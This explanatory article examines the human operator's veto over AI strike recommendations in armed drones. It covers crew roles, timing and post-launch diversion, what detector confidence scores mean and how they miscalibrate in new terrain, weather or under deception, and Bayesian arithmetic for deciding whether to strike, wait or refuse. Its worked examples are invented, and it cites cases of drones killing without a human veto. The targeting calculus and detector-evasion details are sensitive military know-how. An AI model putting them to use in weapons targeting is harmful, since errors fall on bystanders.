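# The human operator's veto over machine recommendations in armed drones

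## What the drone, the machine and the operator each do

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that either carries weapons or is itself the weapon, destroying its target by flying into it. A person flies or supervises it from a distance over a radio or satellite link. Many newer drones come with software that searches the camera picture for objects a military may want to hit. When the software finds one, it can recommend a strike on that object or person, usually with a confidence score, which is a number the software attaches to its label. A veto is the operator's refusal of that recommendation. How much a veto can achieve depends on the aircraft, the weapon and, above all, the time left.

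In an invented case, a large drone circles above a country road. Software analysing its video draws a red box around a pickup truck, labels it an armed vehicle and recommends a strike. The truck is travelling at 60 km/h and the first houses of a village are one kilometre ahead, so it will reach them in sixty seconds. A missile would take about twenty-five seconds to arrive, and the blast must happen at least five seconds before the truck reaches the houses. That leaves the operator about half a minute to decide.

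### Who is involved

The aircraft in this scene is the same type as the American MQ-9 Reaper, which is 11 metres long and carries up to eight Hellfire missiles. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* page, a pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, while a sensor operator runs the cameras and guides the weapons. The two usually sit in the continental United States, and a separate ground station near the battlefield handles take-off and landing. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* also lists a mission coordinator "when required".

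Other people take part from elsewhere, sometimes very far from one another. Intelligence analysts watch the video, a commander authorises the strike, and a military lawyer may advise the commander on whether it is lawful. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes a strike in which an American drone killed American troops. An analyst in Indiana monitored the video to help prevent mistakes, while Marines at a patrol base 12 miles from the fighting were responsible for deciding whether to call in a missile. With a crew like this, "the operator" means whoever can still stop the weapon at a given moment, and that person changes as the strike proceeds.

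A small front-line drone has far fewer people behind it. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, describes as a small, relatively cheap aircraft whose pilot wears a virtual-reality headset and steers by live video. Resilience Media puts a typical FPV strike team at three to six people, including a pilot, a navigator, a technician and guards. That list includes no analyst or lawyer, so any input from them has to reach the pilot mostly beforehand, as orders.

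The Hornet, which Ukrainian units fly against Russian supply trucks, is somewhat bigger and has more software. According to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, it has a polystyrene body, a two-metre wingspan and a range of more than 100 km, and costs $6,000. UNITED24 Media, citing the German newspaper BILD, reports that the software highlights and ranks possible targets, and that an operator approves the selected ones before the drone strikes. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, a Ukrainian drone officer says that units send drones to their own section of road "in hunting mode". Intelligence staff supply the priorities, such as a type of vehicle with a certain cargo, and both the AI tools and the operator then pick targets.

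### From detection to impact

A strike begins with detection. Software does most of this, checking the video for shapes that match the objects in its training data. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI on Ukrainian drones improves particular functions, such as recognising a target, tracking it and flying the last stretch, but typically does not find, select and engage targets alone. At this stage the operator has no proposal to refuse. A veto can later stop a wrong proposal, but it can't correct a missed target. If the software misses a rocket launcher, it makes no proposal, and somebody has to spot the launcher unaided.

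The machine then recommends a target, such as a truck, by marking it with a red box. The crew can zoom in, switch from the infrared to the daylight camera, or ask the analysts where the truck came from. Refusing the recommendation at this point is physically easy, and the crew can lose only the chance to hit the truck.

Launch closely follows approval. *MQ-1 airstrike stops car bomb*, Clausen's Air Force account of a Predator crew supporting troops in Iraq, gives the sequence of calls: "Cleared hot" (permission to fire), "Lasing target" (the laser that guides the missile is on the vehicle), "Rifle" (the missile is away), "25 seconds", and "Splash" (impact). Until the "Rifle" call, the crew or the commander can call off the attack.

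With some weapons, the operator can still refuse after launch by moving the guidance laser so that the missile follows it to somewhere harmless, which pilots call "shift cold". The BBC's *How "shift cold" works* describes a case from September 2015 in which a coalition drone had already released its weapon at an Islamic State checkpoint in Syria when a motorcycle approached, and the crew steered the weapon into an empty field. According to an article at Just Security, a law and policy journal, the technique works mainly with laser-guided weapons. Bombs that steer by satellite navigation to a point programmed before release typically cannot change course, so the operator can refuse only until release. Flight times run from under 30 seconds to over a minute, and in that time the operator has to decide and the weapon has to change course. A bomb manoeuvres less well than a missile, and a 2,000-pound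 bomb has to land much farther away than a small Hellfire to spare the same bystanders. The crew also needs clear live video and somewhere safe to send the weapon. American doctrine calls the post-launch abort "a procedure of last resort" and tells planners not to offer it to decision makers as a way of reducing civilian harm.

In the scene, the crew can divert the missile into the fields beside the road for perhaps the first half of its flight, though that fraction is a guess. The last moment to divert it depends on the missile's height and speed and on how far it must swerve, so the crew can't count on a fixed number of seconds.

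With a Hornet over the same road, the order of events changes because the drone is the missile. It is already in flight throughout the search, and approval starts its final dive. Machine vision then takes over, which the Institute for the Study of War defines as software that memorises the image of a target and stays locked on it even when it moves. According to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*, the camera allows the drone to acquire a target at 300 to 500 metres on average and then dive autonomously. Modern Ghana's article gives a speed of up to 200 km/h at impact, or about 56 metres a second. At that speed, the dive lasts roughly five to nine seconds.

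A pilot with a working link might still break off in that time, if the software permits it, but often there will be no link. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that the Hornet can steer itself to a precise hit after the operator has lost contact. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, notes that this kind of guidance makes a drone immune to jamming because it needs no link, but without a link the operator cannot veto the strike. Bentley (2022) explains in *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* that a Reaper that loses contact instead flies to a preprogrammed area until the crew regains control.

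### Approval, veto, hold

The operator looking at the red box can approve the strike, veto it or hold. A veto means either withholding approval or actively calling off the attack. A hold means waiting and looking again. In the Afghan case, the Predator pilot called a hold when figures appeared on the infrared picture, saying, "Standby on these. They could be animals in the field." Seconds later the pilot saw muzzle flashes and took the figures for the enemy.

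With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire unless a person approves, while with a human on the loop, the machine proceeds unless a person stops it. An operator in the loop who is unsure of the truck can therefore keep looking, and the truck will not be struck. An operator on the loop who is unsure must command a hold in time, or the strike will go ahead. Even in the loop, a hold becomes a refusal once the truck reaches the houses, whether or not anyone intended that.

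Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, tie the choice between these arrangements to speed. A human in the loop suits decisions spaced far enough apart for the person to evaluate what the machine proposes, while a human on the loop suits cases in which human decisions may come too slowly. The truck on the road fits neither case well, because the operator has to consider the recommendation before approving it, but at a pace better suited to supervision.

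Policy also partly determines the arrangement, and the same hardware can run with the operator "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches the first term roughly to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and the second to its operator-supervised ones. The article's example is the Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

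Some drones have killed people without an operator who could veto the strike. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two soldiers. The drones' maker said that AI identified the targets and that humans had chosen only the area.

### Control of the aircraft and knowledge of the target

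The drone's crew can turn the aircraft, point the camera and withhold the missile, but they can do all of this without knowing what is in the truck below. If they have only the video in which the software found its target, they are checking its recommendation against the same evidence it used. A pipe that the software misidentifies as a gun barrel may well look like one to the crew too, particularly with a red box around it. To check independently, they would need another source, such as a soldier with a view of the road or a record of where the truck spent the morning.

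On a small drone the gap can be even wider. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Ukrainian report on battlefield AI, Martyshchenko quotes a user who praised the software because it picks out a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a little square, when the operator may not even see the target. This helps with hitting trucks, but it makes the operator's approval a nearly worthless check on the machine, because the operator has nothing to compare the square with. The United States similarly told a group of government experts on autonomous weapons that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and yet exercise "little, if any, judgment" by reflexively pressing a button to approve what the system recommends (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

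People can also misread an image without software prompting them. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* describes a Predator crew watching passengers in a pickup on infrared. The sensor operator found it odd that they all had a cold spot on the chest. The pilot said such men hid things under their clothes to prevent identification, so the crew began to treat the absence of a visible weapon as a sign of a concealed one.

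### Where the seconds go

Transmission takes up part of the half-minute. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* puts the satellite delay at 0.25 to 1.0 seconds each way. The crew sees the truck where it was up to a second ago, and a command takes up to another second to arrive. At 60 km/h, the truck travels between 8 and 33 metres during that round trip. An officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor* described a six-second delay for early Predator crews. Thirtyacre also had 29 fighter pilots fly 348 simulated dogfights with various delays, and concluded that delay in the link acts much like slow human decision-making and compounds it. The size of the effect will not carry over to a strike on a truck, which does not need the constant steering of a dogfight, but a late shift cold also requires steering.

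The minute might divide as follows. The link delays and the missile's flight time come from published figures, and everything else is assumed for this scenario.

| Step | Seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Picture reaches the crew | 1 | Thirtyacre: 0.25 to 1.0 |
| Noticing the red box | 3 | assumed |
| Looking at the truck | 12 | assumed |
| Deciding, and clearing it with the commander | 10 | assumed |
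| Laser on, trigger | 3 | assumed |
| Command reaches the aircraft | 1 | Thirtyacre: 0.25 to 1.0 |
| Missile in flight | 25 | Clausen: 25 |
| Margin before the houses | 5 | assumed |

The operator spends twelve of the sixty seconds examining the truck. Most of the other steps are hard to shorten, so any delay tends to reduce this time. If the software marks the truck ten seconds later, the operator has only two seconds to examine it, but still formally has the veto.

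Real crews have had more time, though not always much. In the Afghan case, 31 seconds passed between the pilot's report of muzzle flashes and an order from the Marines. Clausen's crew took just under two minutes to decide whether to strike an armoured vehicle heading for some 800 friendly troops. The missile hit when the vehicle was about a minute from the troops, and the size of the explosion left little doubt that it was a car bomb, so a long hold could have been disastrous. In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional strike that the monitoring group Airwars based on existing technology, an analyst has three minutes to review the machine's evidence against a suspect and still skips part of it.

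Given such numbers, there are three views on what a veto is worth when the operator has only seconds to use it. Ramos (2026), who led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues for human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People*, and on this view a person who can refuse is indispensable. Others hold that it is too late for meaningful control by the time the red box appears, and that people must exercise it before the attack, when they choose the area, the kinds of target and the rules. A third group considers slow human judgement the greater danger, and can cite the car bomb. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it.

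## What the machine's confidence score means

The confidence score on a vehicle often measures only how closely part of the image resembles the vehicles in the software's training data, and even that measurement can be well off. If a red box around a pickup truck is labeled "vehicle, hostile, 92%", an operator with twelve seconds to look could easily take this for a 92% chance that the truck belongs to the enemy.

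### From pixels to a label

The software first has to find the truck. It is usually a neural network, a program that gets its settings from thousands of labelled example pictures rather than from written rules. For each video frame, it draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box an object type and a score between 0 and 1. The designers choose a cut-off, say 0.5, and the screen shows only the boxes that score above it.

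A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame, so the truck stays one object as it moves. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began applying AI to drone video in 2017, had trouble with this at first. Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the programme, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the software assessed each frame separately, so the boxes flickered on and off and analysts quickly stopped using it. Tracking reduces the flicker, but it can carry a wrong label forward as easily as a right one. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) notes that analysing every frame also takes time and computing power. If the software skips frames, the tracker has longer gaps to bridge, and two similar trucks can swap labels.

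Classification narrows "vehicle" to something like "pickup with a mounted gun". Fusion then adds data from other sensors, such as a radar track or an intercepted phone signal. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the American platform that puts all this on one map drew on 179 data sources at U.S. Central Command in 2024. A picture of a truck rarely shows whose side it is on, so the word "hostile" usually has to come from fusion or from a rule such as "any armed vehicle north of the river".

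The label therefore combines several claims, and the 92% may apply to only one of them. Suppose there is a 92% chance that the object is a pickup, an 80% chance that such a pickup carries a gun, and a 70% chance that an armed pickup on this road is the enemy's. The chance that all three are true is 0.92 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 52%. If the screen shows 92% beside the word "hostile", a roughly even chance looks like near certainty.

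### Why the score is not automatically a probability

Even the narrow claim "this is an armed pickup" may not have a 92% chance of being true. For each type of object on its list, the network computes a raw number, z. Many classifiers then apply a formula called softmax:

score of one type = e^z for that type ÷ the sum of e^z over all types

If the raw numbers are 4.0 for an armed pickup, 1.3 for an ordinary pickup and 0 for a tractor, the armed pickup gets a score of 92%. If training had made every raw number twice as large, the software would rank the types in the same order and make the same mistakes, but the score would be 99.5%. Softmax also forces the scores to add up to 100% across the types on the list. If the drone sees a horse trailer and that type is not on the list, the software still divides the 100% among the pickups and the tractor, and one of them may get a high score.

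*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) gives the example of a network that judges whether a picture contains a vehicle. Its scores obey the basic rules of probability, but nothing guarantees that they match how often it is right. The scores were too close to 0 and 1, so the network was overconfident both when it judged that a vehicle was present and when it judged that none was.

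### Calibration

A machine is calibrated if its scores match its results: of all the recommendations it scores at 90%, 90% are correct. To check this, testers need a set of recommendations for which they know the truth. They sort these into groups with similar scores, called bins, and compare the average score in each bin with the share that was right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines as the average gap, weighted by the size of each bin:

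ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accᵢ − confᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of recommendations in bin i, N is the total number, accᵢ is the share of recommendations in the bin that were right, and confᵢ is their average score. If a machine makes 100 recommendations, all scored 90%, and 75 are right, there is one bin and the ECE is |0.75 − 0.90| = 0.15. An operator relying on the scores would expect 10 mistakes, but the machine makes 25.

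Adding 300 less confident recommendations changes the picture:

| Score shown | Recommendations | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 60% | 300 | 186 | 62% | 0.02 |

The ECE is now (100/400) × 0.15 + (300/400) × 0.02, or about 0.05. This average is low, but the machine is still as overconfident as before at 90%, where an operator is most likely to approve. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* therefore suggests the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for uses where a big mistake matters more than the average. The maximum calibration error here is still 0.15.

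An operator is unlikely to discover from experience that a machine's confidence scores don't match its accuracy. Over ten recommendations scored 90%, a perfectly calibrated machine will get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance, so seven out of ten proves little. After a veto, the crew may never learn whether the machine was right. Good calibration is also not enough to make a score useful. A machine that gives every object 50% and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the operator decide which recommendations to veto.

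The measured error also depends on what the testers count as correct. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied infrared pictures from drones flying at 60 to 130 metres, in which a person fills on average 0.09% of the image. The standard test accepts the machine's box only if the area it shares with a human-drawn box is a large enough fraction of the total area the two cover, usually at least half. For a person 4 pixels wide and 12 high, a box that is two pixels off sideways and one pixel off vertically scores 0.30 and fails. Of the boxes that failed with no other person nearby, 83.8% counted as correct under a measure based on distance.

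Before any correction, the detector's calibration error was a modest 0.065 to 0.069, measured with a version of expected calibration error that also accounts for the box's position. A common training method meant to improve calibration raised the error to between 0.068 and 0.076, because it lowered the scores of boxes drawn around a person. In a strike, that person may be a bystander, and a score that is too low can put the box below the cut-off, so the operator never sees it.

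### New places, bad weather and deception

A calibration result applies only to conditions like those of the test. According to the Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, machine-learning software identifies patterns reliably only where conditions are consistent with its training. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty ground. The models also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

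The cause of such a drop can be hard to identify. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) argues that existing collections of test images cannot separate the causes, partly because they mix places, dates and types of object together. Zhang and Su isolated one cause by placing the same person against a different infrared background, which changed the detector's score. Warm pavement and vehicles can look much like a pedestrian at low resolution.

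Weather can undo much of the benefit of specialised training. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose image models on 18 types of military vehicle, covering growing parts of each picture with artificial rain, snow or solid bars. With about 80% of the picture covered, bars lowered one model's accuracy by 21.6 percentage points and rain lowered it by 60.2. Fine streaks across the whole image apparently make a vehicle harder to recognise than a solid object hiding part of it. The researchers also gave another model extra training on the 18 types, which raised its accuracy on clean pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%. Across all levels of snow, however, their figures average about 30% before the extra training and 32% after it. An operator who relied on the clean results would greatly overestimate the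 model's accuracy in snow.

Damage or noise in the sensor can be just as harmful. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) reports tests on street scenes in which one detector's accuracy measure fell from 43.1 on clean images to 37.1 in fog, 21.5 with motion blur, 7.4 with electronic noise and 5.6 in snow. The pictures came from cars, so the exact numbers won't apply to a drone. Manson told Hendrix that spray on a small boat's lens could similarly stop the software from tracking a ship.

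An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. A high score for a plywood rocket launcher may well be justified, in that the decoy looks like a real one. Other tricks exploit details that people would ignore. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites a demonstration in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign led image-recognition software to classify it with high confidence as a speed limit sign.

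Even when the picture is perfect, the score can be wrong if the mix of objects differs from the mix in the calibration test. If half the pickups in that test carried guns but only one in fifty on this road does, a score of 90% is far too high.

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar settings, reports that their confidence scores can be too high or too low, and that the error can differ by type of object, size and region. An operator therefore can't correct for it by subtracting ten points from every score. Overconfidence is a serious risk, and Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that a targeting algorithm in a new environment will produce answers that are confident and wrong.

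Engineers can correct the scores if they have enough labelled pictures from the new place. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the raw numbers by a constant chosen to make the scores fit the results. But the survey notes that this requires test data from the same conditions, which an army may lack in the first weeks of a campaign. Moving the cut-off is not a simple fix either. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) tried fixed cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7 for filtering a detector's labels and found no consistent pattern across datasets.

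Recalibration also cannot recover objects the detector missed. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a test on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the confidence scores, but the detector still located objects less well than in clear weather. Another study it covers found that in unfamiliar conditions the detector's main error was missing objects. On a drone, the boxes around detected objects could then have well-calibrated scores while a second truck has no box.

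### How accurate recognition is in the field

Few public tests use military pictures, and their results vary greatly. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, ran freely available detectors on 3,316 video frames from European military sites. The detectors had only to find people and vehicles, without distinguishing a tank from a family car. They were scored on average precision, which ranges from 0 to 100%, rising as a detector finds more objects and falling with false alarms and badly placed boxes. The best score on aerial images was 27.1%, after extra training on civilian drone pictures. No detector reached 10% on a stricter version of the measure for small objects seen from the air.

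Average precision is a strict measure, so this does not mean that 73% of the boxes were wrong. A detector could lose marks for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box, which an operator would hardly mind. All the aerial pictures came from a single site in France, and an army would normally train its software on military images first. The researchers conclude that such training is still crucial. Their results are best read as a warning about putting commercial software on a drone unchanged.

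In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) had a general-purpose model name the type of vehicle in 289 pictures cropped from three public videos of war footage from Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third, where the picture quality was low. A complete system would also have to find the vehicles itself, so it would have more chances to fail. Three videos are too few for a reliable average, but the spread shows how little one overall accuracy figure would help an operator who has to judge a particular picture.

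Larger models did better in the tests by van Woerden and colleagues. The largest identified 88.5% of clean pictures correctly without special training on the 18 types, and it held up best when part of the picture was covered. A small drone may not have the computing power to run it.

The accuracy figures that people still quote for Maven are old and don't describe the software of 2026. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the system's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* cites later tests in which the system identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts.

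More recent reports are mostly about speed. CSIS writes that Maven Smart System helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was previously possible, but gives no error rate. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced image-recognition models for Maven, now has formal evaluation criteria and a standard "model card" for each model. It has accredited two models, one of them in Maven. This is progress, but an operator would also need to know how often that model is right when it reports 90% confidence, and over what kind of terrain.

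### When two sources agree

A second source seems the obvious remedy for a doubtful score. How much it helps depends on whether the two sources make the same mistakes. Suppose the software and an analyst each wrongly accept 10 out of every 100 harmless trucks. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept the same harmless truck only once in a hundred times, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. More generally, if each has an error rate e,

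chance that both are wrong = e² + r × e × (1 − e)

where r is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). With r at 0.5, both accept 5.5 harmless trucks in a hundred, and with r at 0.8, they accept 8.2. At that point the second opinion has removed fewer than two of the original ten errors, although the crew can now report that two sources agree.

Sources that rest on the same video, such as the software and a crew that both mistake a pipe for a gun barrel, are likely to have a high r. Matching labels on a hundred frames are not independent evidence either, because the same pipe appears in every frame. In the fictional strike described by Airwars, the software identifies large crates beside a truck and classifies the people loading them as men of military age from their size and gait. A bad camera angle could make both findings wrong.

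Language models can also make detections seem better confirmed than they are. CSIS describes how such models in Maven can take in thousands of detections from the image-recognition software and look for patterns over time. A written summary of "repeated armed vehicle activity" may be useful, but if it draws on the same faulty detections, it is not independent evidence that the truck is armed.

The same applies to an operator who checks the machine by watching its feed. This check helps because a person will not mistake a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign, and may notice that people the software labeled as gunmen are carrying shovels. But the operator cannot see through the dust that confused the software. An opponent can also target both the operator and the software, as with the camouflage in *VFACamou* (2026), which is designed to deceive human observers as well as aerial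 detectors.

A daylight camera on the same aircraft is a somewhat better check on an infrared camera, because engine heat won't make its image misleading, though a cloud may block both. A soldier who can see the truck from the roadside is better still, as long as nobody has told the soldier what the software found.

### What the score leaves out

Even a perfectly calibrated score of 92% would give only the probability that the object fits the label the designers chose. A truck that the software correctly recognises as an army truck may still not be a lawful target, since it may be carrying wounded soldiers or people trying to surrender. Liezenga and colleagues note that with a label as broad as "vehicle", a human operator would still have to assess the threat.

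The score also applies only to the object in its box, not to the rest of the road. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains that ordinary object detectors give no probability that a region is unoccupied. The crew may still be tempted to treat the area outside the boxes as empty, but a verge without boxes could have a child on it whom the detector scored at 0.4, below a cut-off of 0.5.

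The score applies only to the moment the image was taken. A live picture may be only a second old, but a satellite image may be hours old, and the gun it showed may have been moved since. The scene also keeps changing after the operator approves the strike. During the missile's 25-second flight, a truck travelling at 60 km/h covers more than 400 metres and may stop beside a bus.

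## How to work out whether to strike, wait or refuse

An operator given a recommendation can strike now, wait and look again, or refuse. The choice depends on how likely the object is to be a real target, how bad each kind of mistake would be, and how fast the scene is changing. Much of the disagreement about the veto is about these quantities. People who see slow human judgement as the greater danger tend to assume that targets escape quickly or do great harm if spared. Arithmetic can't establish whether they are right, but it can show how quickly targets would have to escape, or how much harm they would have to do, for that view to hold. The numbers in the worked example below are invented.

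### The chance that the object is a real target

Suppose the software examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20% are real targets (the base rate). It recommends a strike on 90% of the real targets (its hit rate) and 10% of the other vehicles (its false alarm rate). It therefore recommends striking 180 of the 200 real targets and 80 of the 800 other vehicles. Of these 260 recommendations, 180, or 69%, are for real targets. An operator who mistook the hit rate for the chance that a recommendation is right would expect 26 errors, but there are 80.

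Bayes' rule puts this count into a formula:

chance of a real target = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [(base rate × hit rate) + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate]

= (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26 = 0.69

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) applies the same formula to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets while a person decides whether to engage.

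Odds are easier to work with than probabilities when more evidence may arrive. The odds are the chance that the vehicle is a target divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The strength of a piece of evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the vehicle is a target than if it isn't. For the recommendation, that ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio gives new odds of 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, which is again a 69% chance.

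Now the drone moves to a quieter road, where only 5% of vehicles are real targets. Of 1,000 vehicles, the software marks 45 of the 50 real targets and 95 of the 950 others. Only 32% of the marked vehicles are real targets, so about two out of three recommendations are wrong, even though the software's error rates haven't changed and the red box looks the same as before.

A low base rate of real targets can make a seemingly excellent weapon dangerous. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical drone that correctly identifies 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes 10% of school buses for armoured vehicles. If the drone meets ten buses for every armoured vehicle, about half of the vehicles it picks out will be buses. With a hundred buses for every armoured vehicle, the share is over 90%. The article suggests flying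 the drone at night, when there are unlikely to be children on the buses, and keeping it 500 feet away from schools. These measures reduce the number of buses the drone meets and the harm if it picks one, but they don't improve the software.

### How sure is sure enough

Let a correct strike be worth +1, a wrongful strike −9 and a refusal 0. If p is the chance that the truck is a real target, then

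value of striking = p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

This is above zero only if p is above the decision threshold of 90%. At 69%, striking is worth about −2.08, so refusing is better.

To approve, the operator would need a 90% chance, or odds of 9. The recommendation alone gives odds of 2.25, so further evidence would need a likelihood ratio of at least 9 ÷ 2.25 = 4. A soldier beside the road might supply it. If soldiers in that position report a mounted gun on 80% of real targets and on 20% of other trucks, such a report has a ratio of 4. Without evidence that strong, the operator should veto. On the quieter road, the odds after a recommendation are only 0.47, so the ratio needed rises to 19. The evidence must also be independent, so a second look at the same video does not count.

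Refusing is not always worth 0, because a real target may go on to kill someone. The general formula is

threshold = L ÷ (L + G)

where L is how much worse it is to strike a non-target than to spare it, and G is how much better it is to strike a real target than to spare it. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) uses an equivalent formula for an operator who receives cases from an automated system. In the example, L is 9 and G is 1. If the truck may be a car bomb, and missing one costs 8, G becomes 9 and the threshold drops to 50%. At 69%, striking is still worth −2.08, but refusing is now worth 0.69 × −8, or about −5.54. Striking is the less bad of the two.

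Doctors use the same reasoning when a test leaves them unsure of a disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that they may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a study that inferred doctors' thresholds from their choices in invented cases of patients with HIV. For hospital patients who might have tuberculosis of the lungs, the probability of disease at which doctors would treat was 79.6% if the patient was stable and 3.4% if the patient was unstable. Requiring the same level of certainty for every drone strike would ignore such differences between cases.

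### The value of waiting

Suppose the truck is farther from the village than in the opening scene, so there is time for a 30-second look with another camera. The look confirms 90% of real targets and wrongly confirms 5% of other vehicles. The operator will strike if the look confirms the target and refuse if it doesn't. During each second of the look, the truck has a 1% chance of moving somewhere the crew can't strike it.

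| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real target, confirmed and struck | 0.692 × 0.90 × 1 | +0.623 |
| Other vehicle, wrongly confirmed and struck | 0.308 × 0.05 × −9 | −0.138 |
| Value if the truck stays | 0.623 − 0.138 | +0.485 |
| Chance that it is still there after 30 seconds | 0.99³⁰ | 0.74 |
| Value of waiting | 0.485 × 0.74 | +0.36 |

Waiting is therefore better than refusing (0) and much better than striking now (−2.08). A truck that passes the look has about a 98% probability of being a real target.

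A faster escape makes the look less valuable:

| Chance of leaving, per second | Still there after 30 seconds | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | +0.48 |
| 1% | 74% | +0.36 |
| 2% | 55% | +0.26 |
| 5% | 21% | +0.10 |
| 10% | 4% | +0.02 |

The value of waiting never falls below zero, however fast the truck may leave, because the operator would otherwise have refused and so loses nothing if the truck drives off during the look. Waiting stops being worthwhile only if the delay causes some other loss. An enemy might shoot the drone down while it circles, or another truck might pass unexamined. With a 1% escape rate, the look is worth taking as long as such losses total less than 0.36, or 0.012 per second. With a 5% escape rate, the limit is about 0.0035 per second.

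A hurried look, like the twelve seconds the operator had in the opening scene, is worth less. If an operator with that little time confirms 70% of real targets and 15% of other vehicles, the value of looking is only about +0.06. This is still better than refusing, but even a small penalty for delay would cancel the advantage.

The escape rate matters more when the operator already has good reason to strike. If other evidence has raised the chance of a real target to 95%, striking now is worth +0.50. With an escape rate of 1% per second, the 30-second look is worth +0.62, so the operator should still wait. If the escape rate is above about 1.7% per second, it is better to strike at once.

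De Rooij and colleagues describe the medical version of this choice, in which a doctor can treat, test first or do neither. Their formulas give two limits for the 30-second look. If the chance of a real target is below 33%, the operator should refuse without looking, because even a positive result would leave that chance under 90%. A recommended truck on the quieter road falls just below this limit, since its chance starts at 32% and a positive result would raise it only to 89.5%. Above 99%, the operator should strike without looking, because even a negative result would leave the chance above 90%. With a 1% escape rate, that upper limit falls to about 96%. Between the limits, looking again is the best choice, provided that it has no other drawback.

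The case for waiting is weakest for the possible car bomb. Suppose a real bomb has a 1% chance each second of reaching its victims before the crew can stop it. Waiting 30 seconds is worth about −1.49, which is better than striking (−2.08) or refusing (−5.54). The operator should strike immediately if the chance is above about 1.5% per second. At 2%, for example, waiting is worth about −2.55. The argument that slow human judgement is dangerous therefore holds only when sparing the target could be disastrous and there is little time to look.

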